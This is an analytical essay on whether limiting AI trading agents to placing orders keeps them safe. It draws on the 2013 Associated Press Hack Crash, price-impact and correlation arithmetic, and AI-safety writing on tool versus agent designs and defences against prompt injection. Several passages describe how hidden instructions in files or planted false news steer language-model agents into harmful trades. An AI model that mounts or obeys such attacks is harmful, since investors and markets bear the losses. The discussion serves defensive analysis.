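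Losses from most other agents' mistakes have no such ceiling. An email assistant might send a confidential plan to a competitor, and its owner could neither have predicted the cost nor got the plan back. A trading firm can usually reverse a mistaken purchase by selling the shares again, at the cost of the spread and any change in price. But the ceiling applies only to the firm's own loss, not to that of an investor elsewhere whose stop-loss order is triggered because the program's selling pushed the price down.

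### Few actions, unlimited subject matter

Action confinement is easy to confuse with domain narrowness, which means limiting an agent's task and knowledge to one part of the world. The two often go together, as in a chess program, but an agent can have either without the other.

| Program | Subject matter | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Chess | Legal moves |
| File assistant with full control of a computer | One person's files | Any command the computer can run |
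| News-reading algorithm | Anything that moves prices | Buy, sell or cancel |
| General assistant with internet access | Anything | Almost anything a person can do online |

The file assistant is a case study in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which proposes safer designs for agents built on language models. Giving the assistant a narrow task, such as renaming songs by artist and title, offers little protection if it can run any command, because a malicious instruction hidden in one file could make it run an attacker's code.

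A news-reading algorithm's subject matter is as wide as the news, so any safety it has must come from how few actions it can take. If that limit is enough, a firm that connected its program to Twitter in 2013 gave it another source of error without adding to the kinds of harm it could do. The same is true of a firm that later replaced its program's word lists with a language model.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) defends this combination of wide knowledge and limited action. He argues that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many systems with bounded tasks. His main example of a safe task that needs broad knowledge is translation. A good translator has to know about sport, history, technical subjects and human motives, but it only turns one piece of text into another.

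For Drexler, the bounds on a task normally include its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. A trading firm can easily specify the first three. The purpose is to profit from news, the scope is placing orders, and the resources are the money in the account. Side effects are harder to specify because every trade can change the price other people get.

Drexler groups trading with missile guidance as a task in which speed will push people to let AI act directly, while people can keep control of slower, strategic decisions. He does not present it as an example of safety. He also warns that broad knowledge could be extremely dangerous when used for "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations". A trading program also seeks profit, so the comparison with translation is reassuring only if the limits on its orders and capital work.

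### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different safeguard in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, distinguishes tools from agents. Both use data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and the user does the driving.

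A news-reading algorithm is an agent by this test. A tool version of the scored program in the Corvane example would display "sell 2,000 shares at $39.95 or better" and wait for a trader to approve the order. The trader could first ask whether the refinery had really exploded. But faster programs would already have traded by then, so a firm that competes on speed has a strong reason to leave the trader out.

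Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the case for order-only programs less than it might seem to. It relies on a person deciding what to do and assumes a fixed set of data, whereas a news feed changes constantly. Karnofsky comes closest to action confinement in remarking that a tool might have a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" for collecting more data. Karnofsky doesn't discuss trading, but a reader's comment below the repost lists high-frequency trading among the areas where speed gives people a reason to build agents.

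The idea grew out of an earlier exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, objected that a trivial "master" program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out the answer. In a news-reading algorithm, the code that sends the orders does this. Karnofsky replied that a master program which could only send packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded person, but conceded that a sufficiently intelligent one would probably find a way to overpower people. But packets of data, unlike orders, can contain anything, including a persuasive email or a computer virus.

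Tallinn thought that a powerful system would be safe only if it had limited interactions with its environment and aimed for enough of something, not as much as possible. Limiting a program to orders largely meets the first condition. Trading programs fit the second less well, because trading firms generally want as much profit as they can get. Tallinn also suspected that Karnofsky's imagined tool might seem safe only because they were picturing it in a narrow domain. That worry doesn't apply to a program limited to orders, because the orders it can place stay the same whatever the news is about.

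Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI, and went from doubting the value of work on AI risk to advocating it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he had once assumed experts had good reasons not to worry, and thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. He came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise, though he doesn't reject the distinction in the post.

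### Choosing from a fixed list

The closest technical match for an order-only program is the "action-selector", the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose against prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads. In the action-selector design, the model can only translate a user's request into one of a few actions that the programmer has defined in advance. For example, a customer service chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. The results of these actions never go back to the model.

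This design makes the file assistant immune to instructions hidden in files, but only because the model never reads the files. A news-reading algorithm can't be protected this way because it has to read text written by strangers.

Another of their designs, "map-reduce", is a better fit. A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a simple answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Other software acts on the answers. In a news-reading version, one copy of the model could read each post and return "buy", "sell" or "nothing", while ordinary code set the size of the order. Hidden instructions in a post could then change only the answer for that post.

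A convincing false report could change the label even if it contained no hidden instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that an attacker who wants the model to label a file as an invoice can supply a real invoice. One wrong label does little damage if the code combines many of them, but a program that trades on the first report of an event acts on a single label.

None of the paper's ten case studies concerns trading, and traders would have difficulty following its guiding principle. The principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action, which the paper defines as one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. A news-reading algorithm is designed to let text trigger trades, so it satisfies the principle only if those trades have no such side effects.

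### What happened in 2013, and what the argument assumes

The events of 23 April 2013 fit the case for limiting programs to orders fairly well. Prices recovered within minutes, although a single recovery can't show that false reports never do lasting damage. Press accounts describe the programs only as trading. People stole the password, wrote the false message and phoned their brokers about it. Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of Themis Trading and an outspoken critic of high-speed trading, told the Portland Press Herald that people alone would not have produced such a reaction, but even his complaint was about how the programs traded.

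These facts show that order-only programs are safe only if orders are harmless by nature. The worst an order could do, whatever prompted it, would be to transfer money and shares between willing parties and perhaps move the price for a while. Other traders see that price and may act on it, so their reactions would have to be harmless too.

The argument also depends on the total size of the orders being bounded. A firm can guarantee this for its own program, as in the example of the $1 million account. But if 5,000 programs each held $200,000 of shares and read the same false report, they could try to sell $1 billion of shares within seconds, without any program exceeding its limits or any firm having chosen the total.

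## The case that wide inputs weaken that safety

The opposing view is that a trading program's safety depends on what makes it act, how many other programs act with it, and how their combined orders affect prices, as well as on what it can do. On this view, a program that reads the whole world's news is only as safe as that news, even if all it can do is place orders.

Two terms help to make the argument precise. Sensing breadth is how many kinds of source and event can reach an agent as input. Coupling is how strongly events in the world change what an agent does, and how strongly its acts change the world. It has three parts, each with its own measure:

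- The world moves the agent. A simple measure is how much an event changes the chance of an order. If a program sells in 1% of ordinary minutes but in 90% of the minutes after a report of an explosion, the report raises the chance of a sale by 89 percentage points.
- Agents move together because they read the same thing. The measure is the correlation between their orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match.
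- The agent moves the world. A trading program does this through price impact, the change in price that its orders cause.

Action confinement, which limits a program to buying, selling and holding, does not stop a firm from adding sources, subscribing to the same feed as its competitors or giving the program more money.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses similar properties to compare AI agents in seven fields, including healthcare, law and payments. Its six properties include how much of an agent's input outsiders write, how strongly its output affects others, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Only trading rated high on all six, so it came out as the most dangerous of the seven fields, even though trading agents have very few possible actions. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and one of the properties is whether safety depends on the model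 alone, which a firm can change by enforcing limits in separate software.

### One bit and the money behind it

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among buy, sell and hold carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, and it carries that much only if the program chooses each equally often. A program that holds 98% of the time, and buys or sells 1% of the time each, conveys about 0.16 bits per decision. Even the program in the earlier example, with 10,000 possible orders, conveys at most 13.3 bits per order, while a 140-character tweet in lower-case letters and spaces can carry about 666 bits.

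A small action set therefore limits how much information passes from the news through the program into the market. Someone who sees only the sale cannot tell that the report was about explosions.

Limiting a decision to 1.58 bits doesn't limit how much money it can move. If a program holds $200,000 of shares, its decision to sell moves up to $200,000. If the firm raises the holding to $200 million, the same decision still carries at most 1.58 bits but can move a thousand times as much money.

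Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a language-model trading agent that had $20,000 to spend. A few false sentences could lead it to commit about $16,000 in the direction the attacker wanted. They call this information injection, which means planting false content that an agent accepts as evidence. It succeeded 62% of the time in their tests, compared with 14% for prompt injection, which plants instructions instead. An agent that trades on a false report is following its instructions to treat news as evidence and act on it.

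### What it costs to mislead a program

Someone can also mislead a program that reads only prices, but they have to place orders to do it, and moving a price is expensive. Price impact grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this one of the most robust regularities found in market data in 30 years. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) surveyed the Tokyo Stock Exchange in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* and found that the relationship held even for individual traders with very different strategies.

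Suppose that selling $10 million of an index fund lowers its price by 0.1%. By the square-root law, a 1% fall takes a hundred times as much selling, or $1 billion. The seller gets an average price about 0.67% below the starting price, so it loses about $6.7 million if it later buys the shares back at the starting price.

A cheaper method is to place large orders and cancel them before they trade, which is illegal and known as spoofing. Navinder Singh Sarao was convicted over his role in the US flash crash of May 2010. According to the AI Incident Database, he set up thousands of futures contracts and refreshed them about 19,000 times before cancelling them. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Even a spoofer needs a trading account and enough money to back the orders, and risks having some of them trade.

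A single post can be enough to mislead a program that reads text. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's tests of fabricated news has a public account but no capital and no access to a broker. An earlier study, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), shows that changing one word may be enough. In its example, a genuine tweet about the mining company BHP said that details of a deal were expected to be "filled in on Tuesday". When an attacker quotes the tweet with "filled" changed to "exercised", a model that had predicted a rise in the share price predicts a fall.

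Posting isn't always so easy, because a program may read only certain accounts. The 2013 hackers first had to break into the Associated Press's account. But they did this with a deceptive email to about ten people, and prices then fell about as much as in the example above, where the fall costs $6.7 million.

### Counting sources

Each new source is another way for a false report to reach a trading program. Suppose a program reads 50 independent sources, and each publishes a false market-moving report on one day in a thousand. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. A program that acts on any single report would therefore trade on false news on about 12 days in a trading year.

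A program that waits for a second report makes a mistake only if at least two sources are wrong on the same day. The chance that at least one of the 50 sources is wrong on a given day is about 4.88%, and the chance that exactly one is wrong is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49, or about 4.76%. The chance that two or more are wrong is therefore about 0.12%, or one day in a little over three years of trading. This overstates the risk, because it counts any two false reports as confirming each other, although they would often concern different events.

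| Independent sources | Daily chance of error, acting on any report | Daily chance of error, waiting for two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Never acts |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |

Adding sources therefore makes both programs less reliable, but the cautious one starts with a much lower risk of error. More sources also help it recognise true reports. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of reporting a real explosion within the first minute. With five sources, the chance of at least two reports is only 26%, so a program that waits for two would usually still be waiting. With 50 sources, the chance is over 99.9%. More sources expose a program to more false reports but also give it more evidence for detecting them. Which effect matters more depends on whether the program uses the extra sources to check a report or only to find more reports to trade on.

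All these figures assume that the sources are independent, so all copies of a message count as one source. Twitter users shared the false Associated Press message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015).

Many sources fall between these extremes, because they make some mistakes together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

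N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The forecasters are equivalent to N independent ones if ρ is 0, and to a single one if ρ is 1. Under the same formula, 50 news outlets whose errors have an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 8.5 independent outlets.

Begin and colleagues ran a simulated prediction market in which copies of the same language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 did not clearly improve accuracy. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten different models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

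Using different companies' models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5. The models in both studies are old, and neither study tested whether models can detect false news. But a firm that asks three models whether a report looks genuine shouldn't assume their answers are independent.

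### Programs that read the same thing

The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose 100 traders each place orders that vary with a standard deviation of one unit, which means that a trader's net purchases or sales are typically about one unit away from average. If the traders act independently, most of the buying and selling cancels out. The standard deviation of the total is

√(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

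where ρ is now the correlation between any two traders' orders. With a correlation of zero this comes to 10 units, and with a correlation of 0.5 it comes to about 71. No trader has placed larger orders than before.

| Correlation between orders | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 3,164 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 7,071 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If traders act independently, a market that is 100 times larger has swings only ten times larger. With a correlation of 0.5 between traders, the swings are almost 100 times larger, so adding traders makes the market hardly any safer.

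A shared news feed can cause firms' orders to become correlated. In the Federal Reserve edition of their study, von Beschwitz and colleagues report evidence that high-frequency traders used RavenPack's scores to decide whether to buy or sell, so one mistaken score could lead several firms to trade in the same direction. After the 2013 crash, Eric Hunsader, founder of the market data firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the market had lost its diversity of traders and that the machines were acting "like lemmings".

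Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation for language models. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between the share's price and its value. About half the variance in the remaining parts persisted however many models they averaged, which implies a correlation of about 0.5, as in the example above. If those parts had been independent, they would have cancelled out in an average over many models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while sharing a maker made no significant difference. The trend with capability is weaker evidence, because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models.

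Correlation isn't harmful in itself. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single share whose true value they knew. When language-model traders with roughly accurate information replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that this information overstated the share's value by 25% to 30%. In a market of only language-model traders, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Mixed, generic comments did not cause a comparable increase.

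The false comments in that experiment were unusually forceful. They came in every round, contradicted only the accurate signal, and told the traders to use the lower value, so they were partly instructions. A single tweet denied after two minutes is a much weaker influence. The experiment is better evidence that a shared falsehood can make a stabilising group of traders destabilising than of how often this would happen.

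The simulated market in Wang and Saxena's study, the one that rated the seven fields, is closer to the case of a single false report. Each agent manages 300 shares of a company and decides every four minutes, based on how a real language model responded to the same kind of situation. A fake headline reports that the company is under investigation. Without any agents, the headline lowers the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents, it causes a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, with 150 agents in 30%, with 200 in 92%, and with 300 or more in every run.

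The 200 agents hold a total of 60,000 shares. In the same market, a sale of 120,000 shares spread over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%. The agents lower the price more with half as many shares because they all sell within four minutes, faster than other traders can buy. When the researchers gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%. These figures apply to a thinly traded share, and it takes more agents to crash a market with more buyers.

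### What sensing adds to the same actions

The square-root law also gives a rough estimate of how much these programs can move prices. In the price-impact example, $1 billion of selling lowers an index fund by 1%. One program that sells $200,000 lowers it by about 0.014%, which nobody would notice. But 5,000 such programs selling on the same report would lower it by 1%, assuming the market responds as it would to one large seller. The fall could well be larger, because Sato and Kanazawa's results for individual traders cover sales that last at least a minute, while the programs would all sell within seconds.

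Better inputs can also increase what an agent achieves with the actions it already has. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how large this increase can be. They measure control as a reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty about the state of a system, in bits. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system first, and show that

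ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_open is the most a controller can reduce the system's uncertainty without sensing its state, ΔH_closed is the reduction with sensing, and I(X;C) is the information the controller gathers about that state. Each bit the controller senses therefore lets it reduce the uncertainty by at most one more bit.

Their simplest example works like a light switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. If it acts blindly, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards, so the controller has achieved zero bits of control. If the controller can see the switch and flips it only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, and the controller has achieved one bit of control with the same two actions. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, it achieves about 0.53 bits.

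Suppose the controller in this example flips the switch whenever its sensor reads "on", and a forger who knows the switch's true position controls the sensor. The forger can show "off" when the switch is on and "on" when it is off, so the switch always ends up on. The forger has taken over the whole bit of control without touching the switch, and the controller has used only its two permitted actions.

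The theorem shows that a list of permitted actions is not enough to determine how much an agent can do, because two programs with the same possible orders can differ greatly if one sees more than the other. It doesn't prove that wide inputs make a trading program dangerous, since it only sets a maximum, and a program gains nothing by sensing things that its actions can't affect. The theorem also measures uncertainty, not money or harm, although Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

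### Why a well-designed program would sell

A firm might hope to build a program that profits from real news and ignores forgeries. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check whether this is possible. The method uses a diagram of which variables affect which others, including the agent's decision and its goal. A variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to it, that is, if some change in the variable would change the decision.

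In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees which high school each applicant attended but not the applicant's race. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects later grades. The best predictor uses the school, so its predictions also respond to race.

A similar diagram for a news-reading algorithm would have an arrow from events at the White House to the Associated Press's posts, another from whoever controls the account to the posts, and a third from the posts to the algorithm's orders. If the posts are useful enough that every optimal policy uses them, the orders will also depend on who has the password, even though the algorithm can't observe who that is.

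Suppose a program holds $200,000 of an index fund. When a report of an attack is true, selling immediately saves $1,000 on average. When it is false, selling loses $1,900, the most the program could have lost by selling during the 2013 fall. If 99% of such reports are true, selling gains an average of $971 per report. It remains profitable as long as more than about 66% are true. A program with no other information therefore makes the most money by selling on every report from the account, including the forged one.

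Everitt and colleagues' method requires a correct diagram and can't show how strong an incentive is. It also describes optimal policies, and real programs are often worse than optimal. But it does show why a program with no programming errors could still make a mistaken sale.

Tero Karppi, a media scholar at the University at Buffalo, came to a similar conclusion about the real event. He told R&D World that the algorithms had worked as designed in the Hack Crash, which is often cited as a system failure. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, by Karppi and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, describes how some programs search Twitter for information that might be valuable and others trade automatically. The connection between them lets a message written for people set off trading by machines. Other traders then copy the reaction. In a passage quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How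 Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy*, Karppi and Crawford write that "when someone or something begins to sell in earnest, other entities follow".

*Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms* (Karppi, 2015) compares the crash with one in Twitter's shares in April 2015. Selerity, a firm that collects financial information by computer, tweeted Twitter's earnings before their official release, and the shares plunged six seconds later. Selerity's report was accurate and the hacked AP tweet was false, so a program that used the same rule to sell after both would have been right only the second time.

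This reading is limited evidence about 2013. Karppi and Crawford studied what commentators wrote about the crash, not the programs themselves, and they warn that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. "Working according to design" is therefore a plausible account of how such programs behave, but it doesn't establish how much of the selling they did. Karppi also says that mistaken predictions in finance mainly cost money, which gives some support to the case for order-only programs. He worries more about the same methods in law enforcement and public services.

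### What a program loses when its inputs are cut

One remedy is to give the program fewer inputs, but this can make it perform worse. In the grade example, Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the applicant's high school, which ends the response to race but makes the predictions less accurate. They call an observation "material" if the best achievable result gets worse without it. Similarly, a trading algorithm that stopped reading posts would no longer respond to forged ones, but it would also lose the profit from real ones.

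In some systems, a controller that acts blindly loses all ability to reduce uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step, and a controller whose every available action adds to the uncertainty. This controller needs to sense a minimum number of bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

Cutting inputs can also remove the evidence needed to check a report. In 2013 the first definite denial of the false report appeared on Twitter, and so did the message from the White House basement that Dataminr used to warn its clients. A firm that kept a newswire but disconnected Twitter would have avoided the original tweet, but if the wire had repeated the false report, the firm's program would have lacked the earliest evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about shutdown buttons, which are an input designers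 want an AI system to respond to. A news agency's retraction is the same kind of input for a trading program.

This is a good argument against the view that narrower inputs are always safer, but extra evidence only helps a program that waits for it. A program that sells within a second of the first report gets no protection from a denial two minutes later. In 2013, some firms had checks that held their programs back. Others had a reason not to wait, since the profit from true news goes to whoever trades first.

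Checking can also fail for part of the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that required a second source ignored the fake headline. The researchers then let the check fail for a random quarter of 800 agents, as might happen if a second outlet copied the first. The other 600 agents did nothing, but the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs. A firm whose program ignored the headline would still have seen the shares it held collapse in price, and if the program also traded on prices, the false report could have affected its trades through the price drop.

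## The case that the market around the program made the crash

A third view is that the crash came mainly from the market around the news-reading programs. Its supporters in 2013 included two critics of high-speed trading, Eric Hunsader of Nanex and Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading. On this view, it matters little who sold first, because programs that never read the tweet deepened the fall, some by cancelling their offers to buy and others by selling in response to falling prices. If this is right, safety rules for news-reading programs would not address most of the cause.

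### Backing away from the market

The day after the crash, Businessweek's *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade?* (2013) reported that most people in the industry thought a handful of algorithms had sold a broad range of assets in response to the tweet. In this account, messages to the exchanges spiked, prices began to drop, and high-frequency firms withdrew. The remaining sell orders met few offers to buy, so prices fell faster.

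Manoj Narang, chief executive of the high-frequency firm Tradeworx, was among those who pulled back, telling his traders to send fewer orders after he saw the spike in messages. When "something is up that you don't know about, you back off," he told Businessweek. He added that once offers thin out, very little trading can move the market a long way.

Other traders described the same behavior less sympathetically. Dennis Dick, of Bright Trading in Las Vegas, complained in the Carrier Management story that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet". The Reformed Broker's *I Survived the Flash Crash of ’13* (2013), a blog post from the day of the crash, objected that so much trading now depended on programs that shut off at the first sign of trouble. It blamed the exchanges, which had become profit-making companies that sold data and fast access. It also blamed a market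 in which people could no longer earn a living as market makers.

According to Gandel, Hunsader said that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, a faster withdrawal than in the flash crash of May 2010. The figure probably refers to orders waiting in the book, since completed trades soared.

Cancelling an offer to buy reduces the risk to the trading firm, but it leaves fewer offers to absorb the next sale. Limits on a firm's losses don't prevent these cancellations, and can cause them if the program stops trading whenever losses approach a limit.

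### How a thin order book deepens a fall

Market makers normally steady prices by buying when others want to sell. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) calls this negative feedback and contrasts it with the positive feedback from momentum traders, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. When market makers withdraw, momentum traders have more influence on prices.

Suppose someone who believes the tweet sells 100,000 shares of an index fund, and price-following programs then sell another 4,000 shares for every cent that the price drops. For simplicity, suppose also that the price falls in proportion to sales, by one cent for every 10,000 shares. The first sale lowers the price by 10 cents. The programs respond by selling 40,000 shares, which takes off another 4 cents, then 16,000 shares, which takes off 1.6 cents, and so on. The total fall is

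10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 cents

If market makers cancel half their offers to buy, selling 5,000 shares is enough to lower the price by a cent. The first sale now lowers the price by 20 cents, and each cent of decline causes a further 0.8 cents. The total fall is 20 / (1 − 0.8), or 100 cents. Halving the liquidity makes the fall six times as large, although the original seller and the price-following programs behave as before. If liquidity were slightly lower, each cent of decline would cause at least one more, and the price would keep falling until buyers came back.

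Hunsader thought price-following programs had started selling once prices began to fall. He also suggested that some of them had detected the bad news without trading on it, and so sold sooner than usual when prices moved. If so, the tweet both started the selling and made other programs quicker to join it.

Stop-loss orders add to the selling in the same way. *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013) gives an example from Gary Kaltbaum, president of Kaltbaum Capital Management. Citigroup shares dropped from $46.49 to $45.88, then rebounded to $46.47. An investor with a stop at $45.90 would have sold near the bottom and missed a gain of 57 cents a share, or 1.2%. The sale would also have pushed the price towards the next investor's stop.

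Wang and Saxena reach a similar view in their study of fabricated news. They estimate that a false post that fools one small trading agent costs it only $5 to $20 in worse prices. The effect grows faster than the number of agents if their orders arrive within a few seconds of each other. Even so, Wang and Saxena think a crash on the scale of 2013 would also require thin liquidity and no time for people to step in.

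### The race after a jump in value

The model behind the break-even equation explains why market makers have good reason to cancel their quotes. Baldauf and Mollner took that model from Cramton, Budish and Shim. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* argues that continuous trading is a design flaw. An exchange that trades continuously processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a tiny advantage in speed can decide who makes money.

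Suppose a market maker is offering to buy a share at $99.99 when news cuts the share's value from $100 to $99.90. The offer is now 9 cents too high. The market maker tries to cancel it while other fast traders try to sell at $99.99. If ten firms, including the market maker, are equally quick, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise the fastest seller gains 9 cents at the market maker's expense. A slow market maker gets the news after a delay and always cancels too late.

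If all jumps are 10 cents up or down, and the spread is less than 20 cents, the equation becomes

λ_jump × (10 − s/2) = λ_invest × s/2

which gives

s = 20 × λ_jump / (λ_jump + λ_invest)

Here s is again the spread in cents, and the other two terms are the numbers of jumps and investor trades per minute.

| Jumps a minute | Investor trades a minute | Spread | Income from investors, and loss to fast traders, each minute |
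|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 cents | 9 cents |
| 3 | 9 | 5 cents | 22.5 cents |
| 9 | 9 | 10 cents | 45 cents |

With one jump a minute, a slow market maker loses 9 cents on the jump and earns one cent from each of nine investors. With three jumps, it loses 7.5 cents on each and needs 2.5 cents from each investor to break even. The model describes a market that has settled down, so applying it to the minutes after a tweet assumes that market makers revise their expectations very quickly.

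In the model, the number of firms that pay to be fast equals the market makers' income from investors divided by each firm's cost of speed. If speed costs each firm 3 cents a minute, three firms buy it in the top row of the table and 15 in the bottom row. In every row, the firms' total spending on speed equals what investors pay in half-spreads.

Later evidence confirms that such races happen. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015. Records of completed trades and cancellations show only the winner of a race, but these messages also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, an NBER summary of their work, this let them observe the races directly.

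The model supports only part of the critics' case. It explains why market makers cancel their orders, why slower ones absorb the losses and why spreads widen. But in the model, the price moves straight to the share's new value and stays there. A fall goes too far only if some traders sell because others have sold, and the model has no such traders.

### The tweet on the Toronto exchange

Baldauf and Mollner used the false tweet to test the model's predictions about fast and slow traders. In the first moments after news, fast traders should supply relatively less liquidity because they cancel their old quotes. After that, they should supply relatively more because they win the race to the front of the queue at the new price. Baldauf and Mollner published the study in the *Journal of Financial Markets* in 2022, with the same two findings as the 2016 version, which gives the details.

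The data cover all 2,367 securities quoted or traded in Toronto that day, including shares, funds and warrants. For each trade, the exchange recorded the price, the quantity and usually the brokers on both sides. Eighty-nine brokers appeared by name, and the researchers treated all anonymous trading as a 90th participant. In most trades, they could tell whose order had been waiting in the book, and so who had supplied the liquidity, by comparing the trade's price with the latest quotes.

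The exchange didn't record how fast anyone was, so the researchers built a speed index from the morning's trading. Whenever the best offer to buy rose or the best offer to sell fell, they looked at the first 100 lots traded at the new price (a lot is usually 100 shares). They calculated the percentage of these lots each participant had supplied, then rescaled the results so that the slowest participant scored 0 and the fastest 1. A high percentage means a participant's clients tend to be first in the queue. Two participants scored at least 0.8 and supplied 38.1% of the liquidity, while 86 scored 0.2 or less and supplied 46.1%.

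The researchers then divided the day into three windows and left out everything after 13:10:00, because the first denial arrived two seconds later.

| Window | Time | Lots traded | Lots per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tweet | 9:30:00 to 13:07:40 | 1,660,735 | 127 |
| First reaction | 13:07:40 to 13:08:10 | 1,144 | 38 |
| Rest of the fall | 13:08:10 to 13:10:00 | 49,603 | About 450 |

Baldauf and Mollner compared a faster participant with one 0.70 lower on the speed index, a gap equal to the range that covers the middle half of the liquidity supplied. Relative to the morning, the faster participant's supply of liquidity fell by 11.55 lots per second more than the slower one's in the first-reaction window, then rose by 46.29 lots per second more during the rest of the price fall.

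The timing was profitable. Compared with the morning, suppliers of liquidity did about 2 Canadian cents per lot worse during the first reaction and about 2 cents better during the rest of the fall. Over the two windows together, the faster participant's profits rose by C$0.79 per second more than the slower one's. The researchers estimated that an average participant earned at most C$0.71 per second from supplying liquidity in the morning, so the gain from speed was about as large as a participant's normal earnings from that activity. Over 140 seconds, the gain came to only about C$110.

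These profits are also provisional. The researchers valued every trade at the 13:10:00 price, near the bottom, because they wanted to know how traders respond to news they have no reason to doubt. A slow market maker that bought at 13:08 and held for five minutes got most or all of its money back.

Some brokers, known as designated market makers, had a contract with the exchange to keep spreads narrow in particular securities. After accounting for speed, Baldauf and Mollner found no systematic difference between these brokers and others in whether they stayed in the market. Either the designated firms failed to step in, or others supplied enough liquidity that they didn't need to.

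### How strong the Toronto evidence is

The study covers one event on one day. Its timestamps are only to the second, so it can't show the order of events in races that take a small fraction of a second. Its data also identify brokers, not their clients, so a large bank's trades might come from small savers, pension funds and high-frequency firms. The results are reliable only if traders didn't change brokers, or switch to trading anonymously, because of the tweet. Baldauf and Mollner reasonably consider such changes unlikely within two minutes.

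A bigger problem is that speed and size are hard to separate. The speed index correlates at 0.977 with how much each participant traded that day. The two fastest participants each supplied about 23 lots per second in the morning. Total trading was 70% lower in the first-reaction window, so if everyone had cut back by the same proportion, each would have supplied about 16 fewer lots per second. The study's estimate is that supply fell by 16.5 lots per second more for a participant at the top of the speed scale than for one at the bottom. For the rest of the fall, the same calculation gives an increase of about 59 lots, and the study's estimate is 66. Most of both results could therefore come from changes in total trading, with little change in the fast participants' share.

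Even the lull in the first window may have little to do with the tweet. The 30-second window began ten seconds before the tweet appeared, and if Nanex is right that the market first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, only the last five seconds of the window captured any reaction. The comparison period also includes the market's opening, when trading is usually heaviest.

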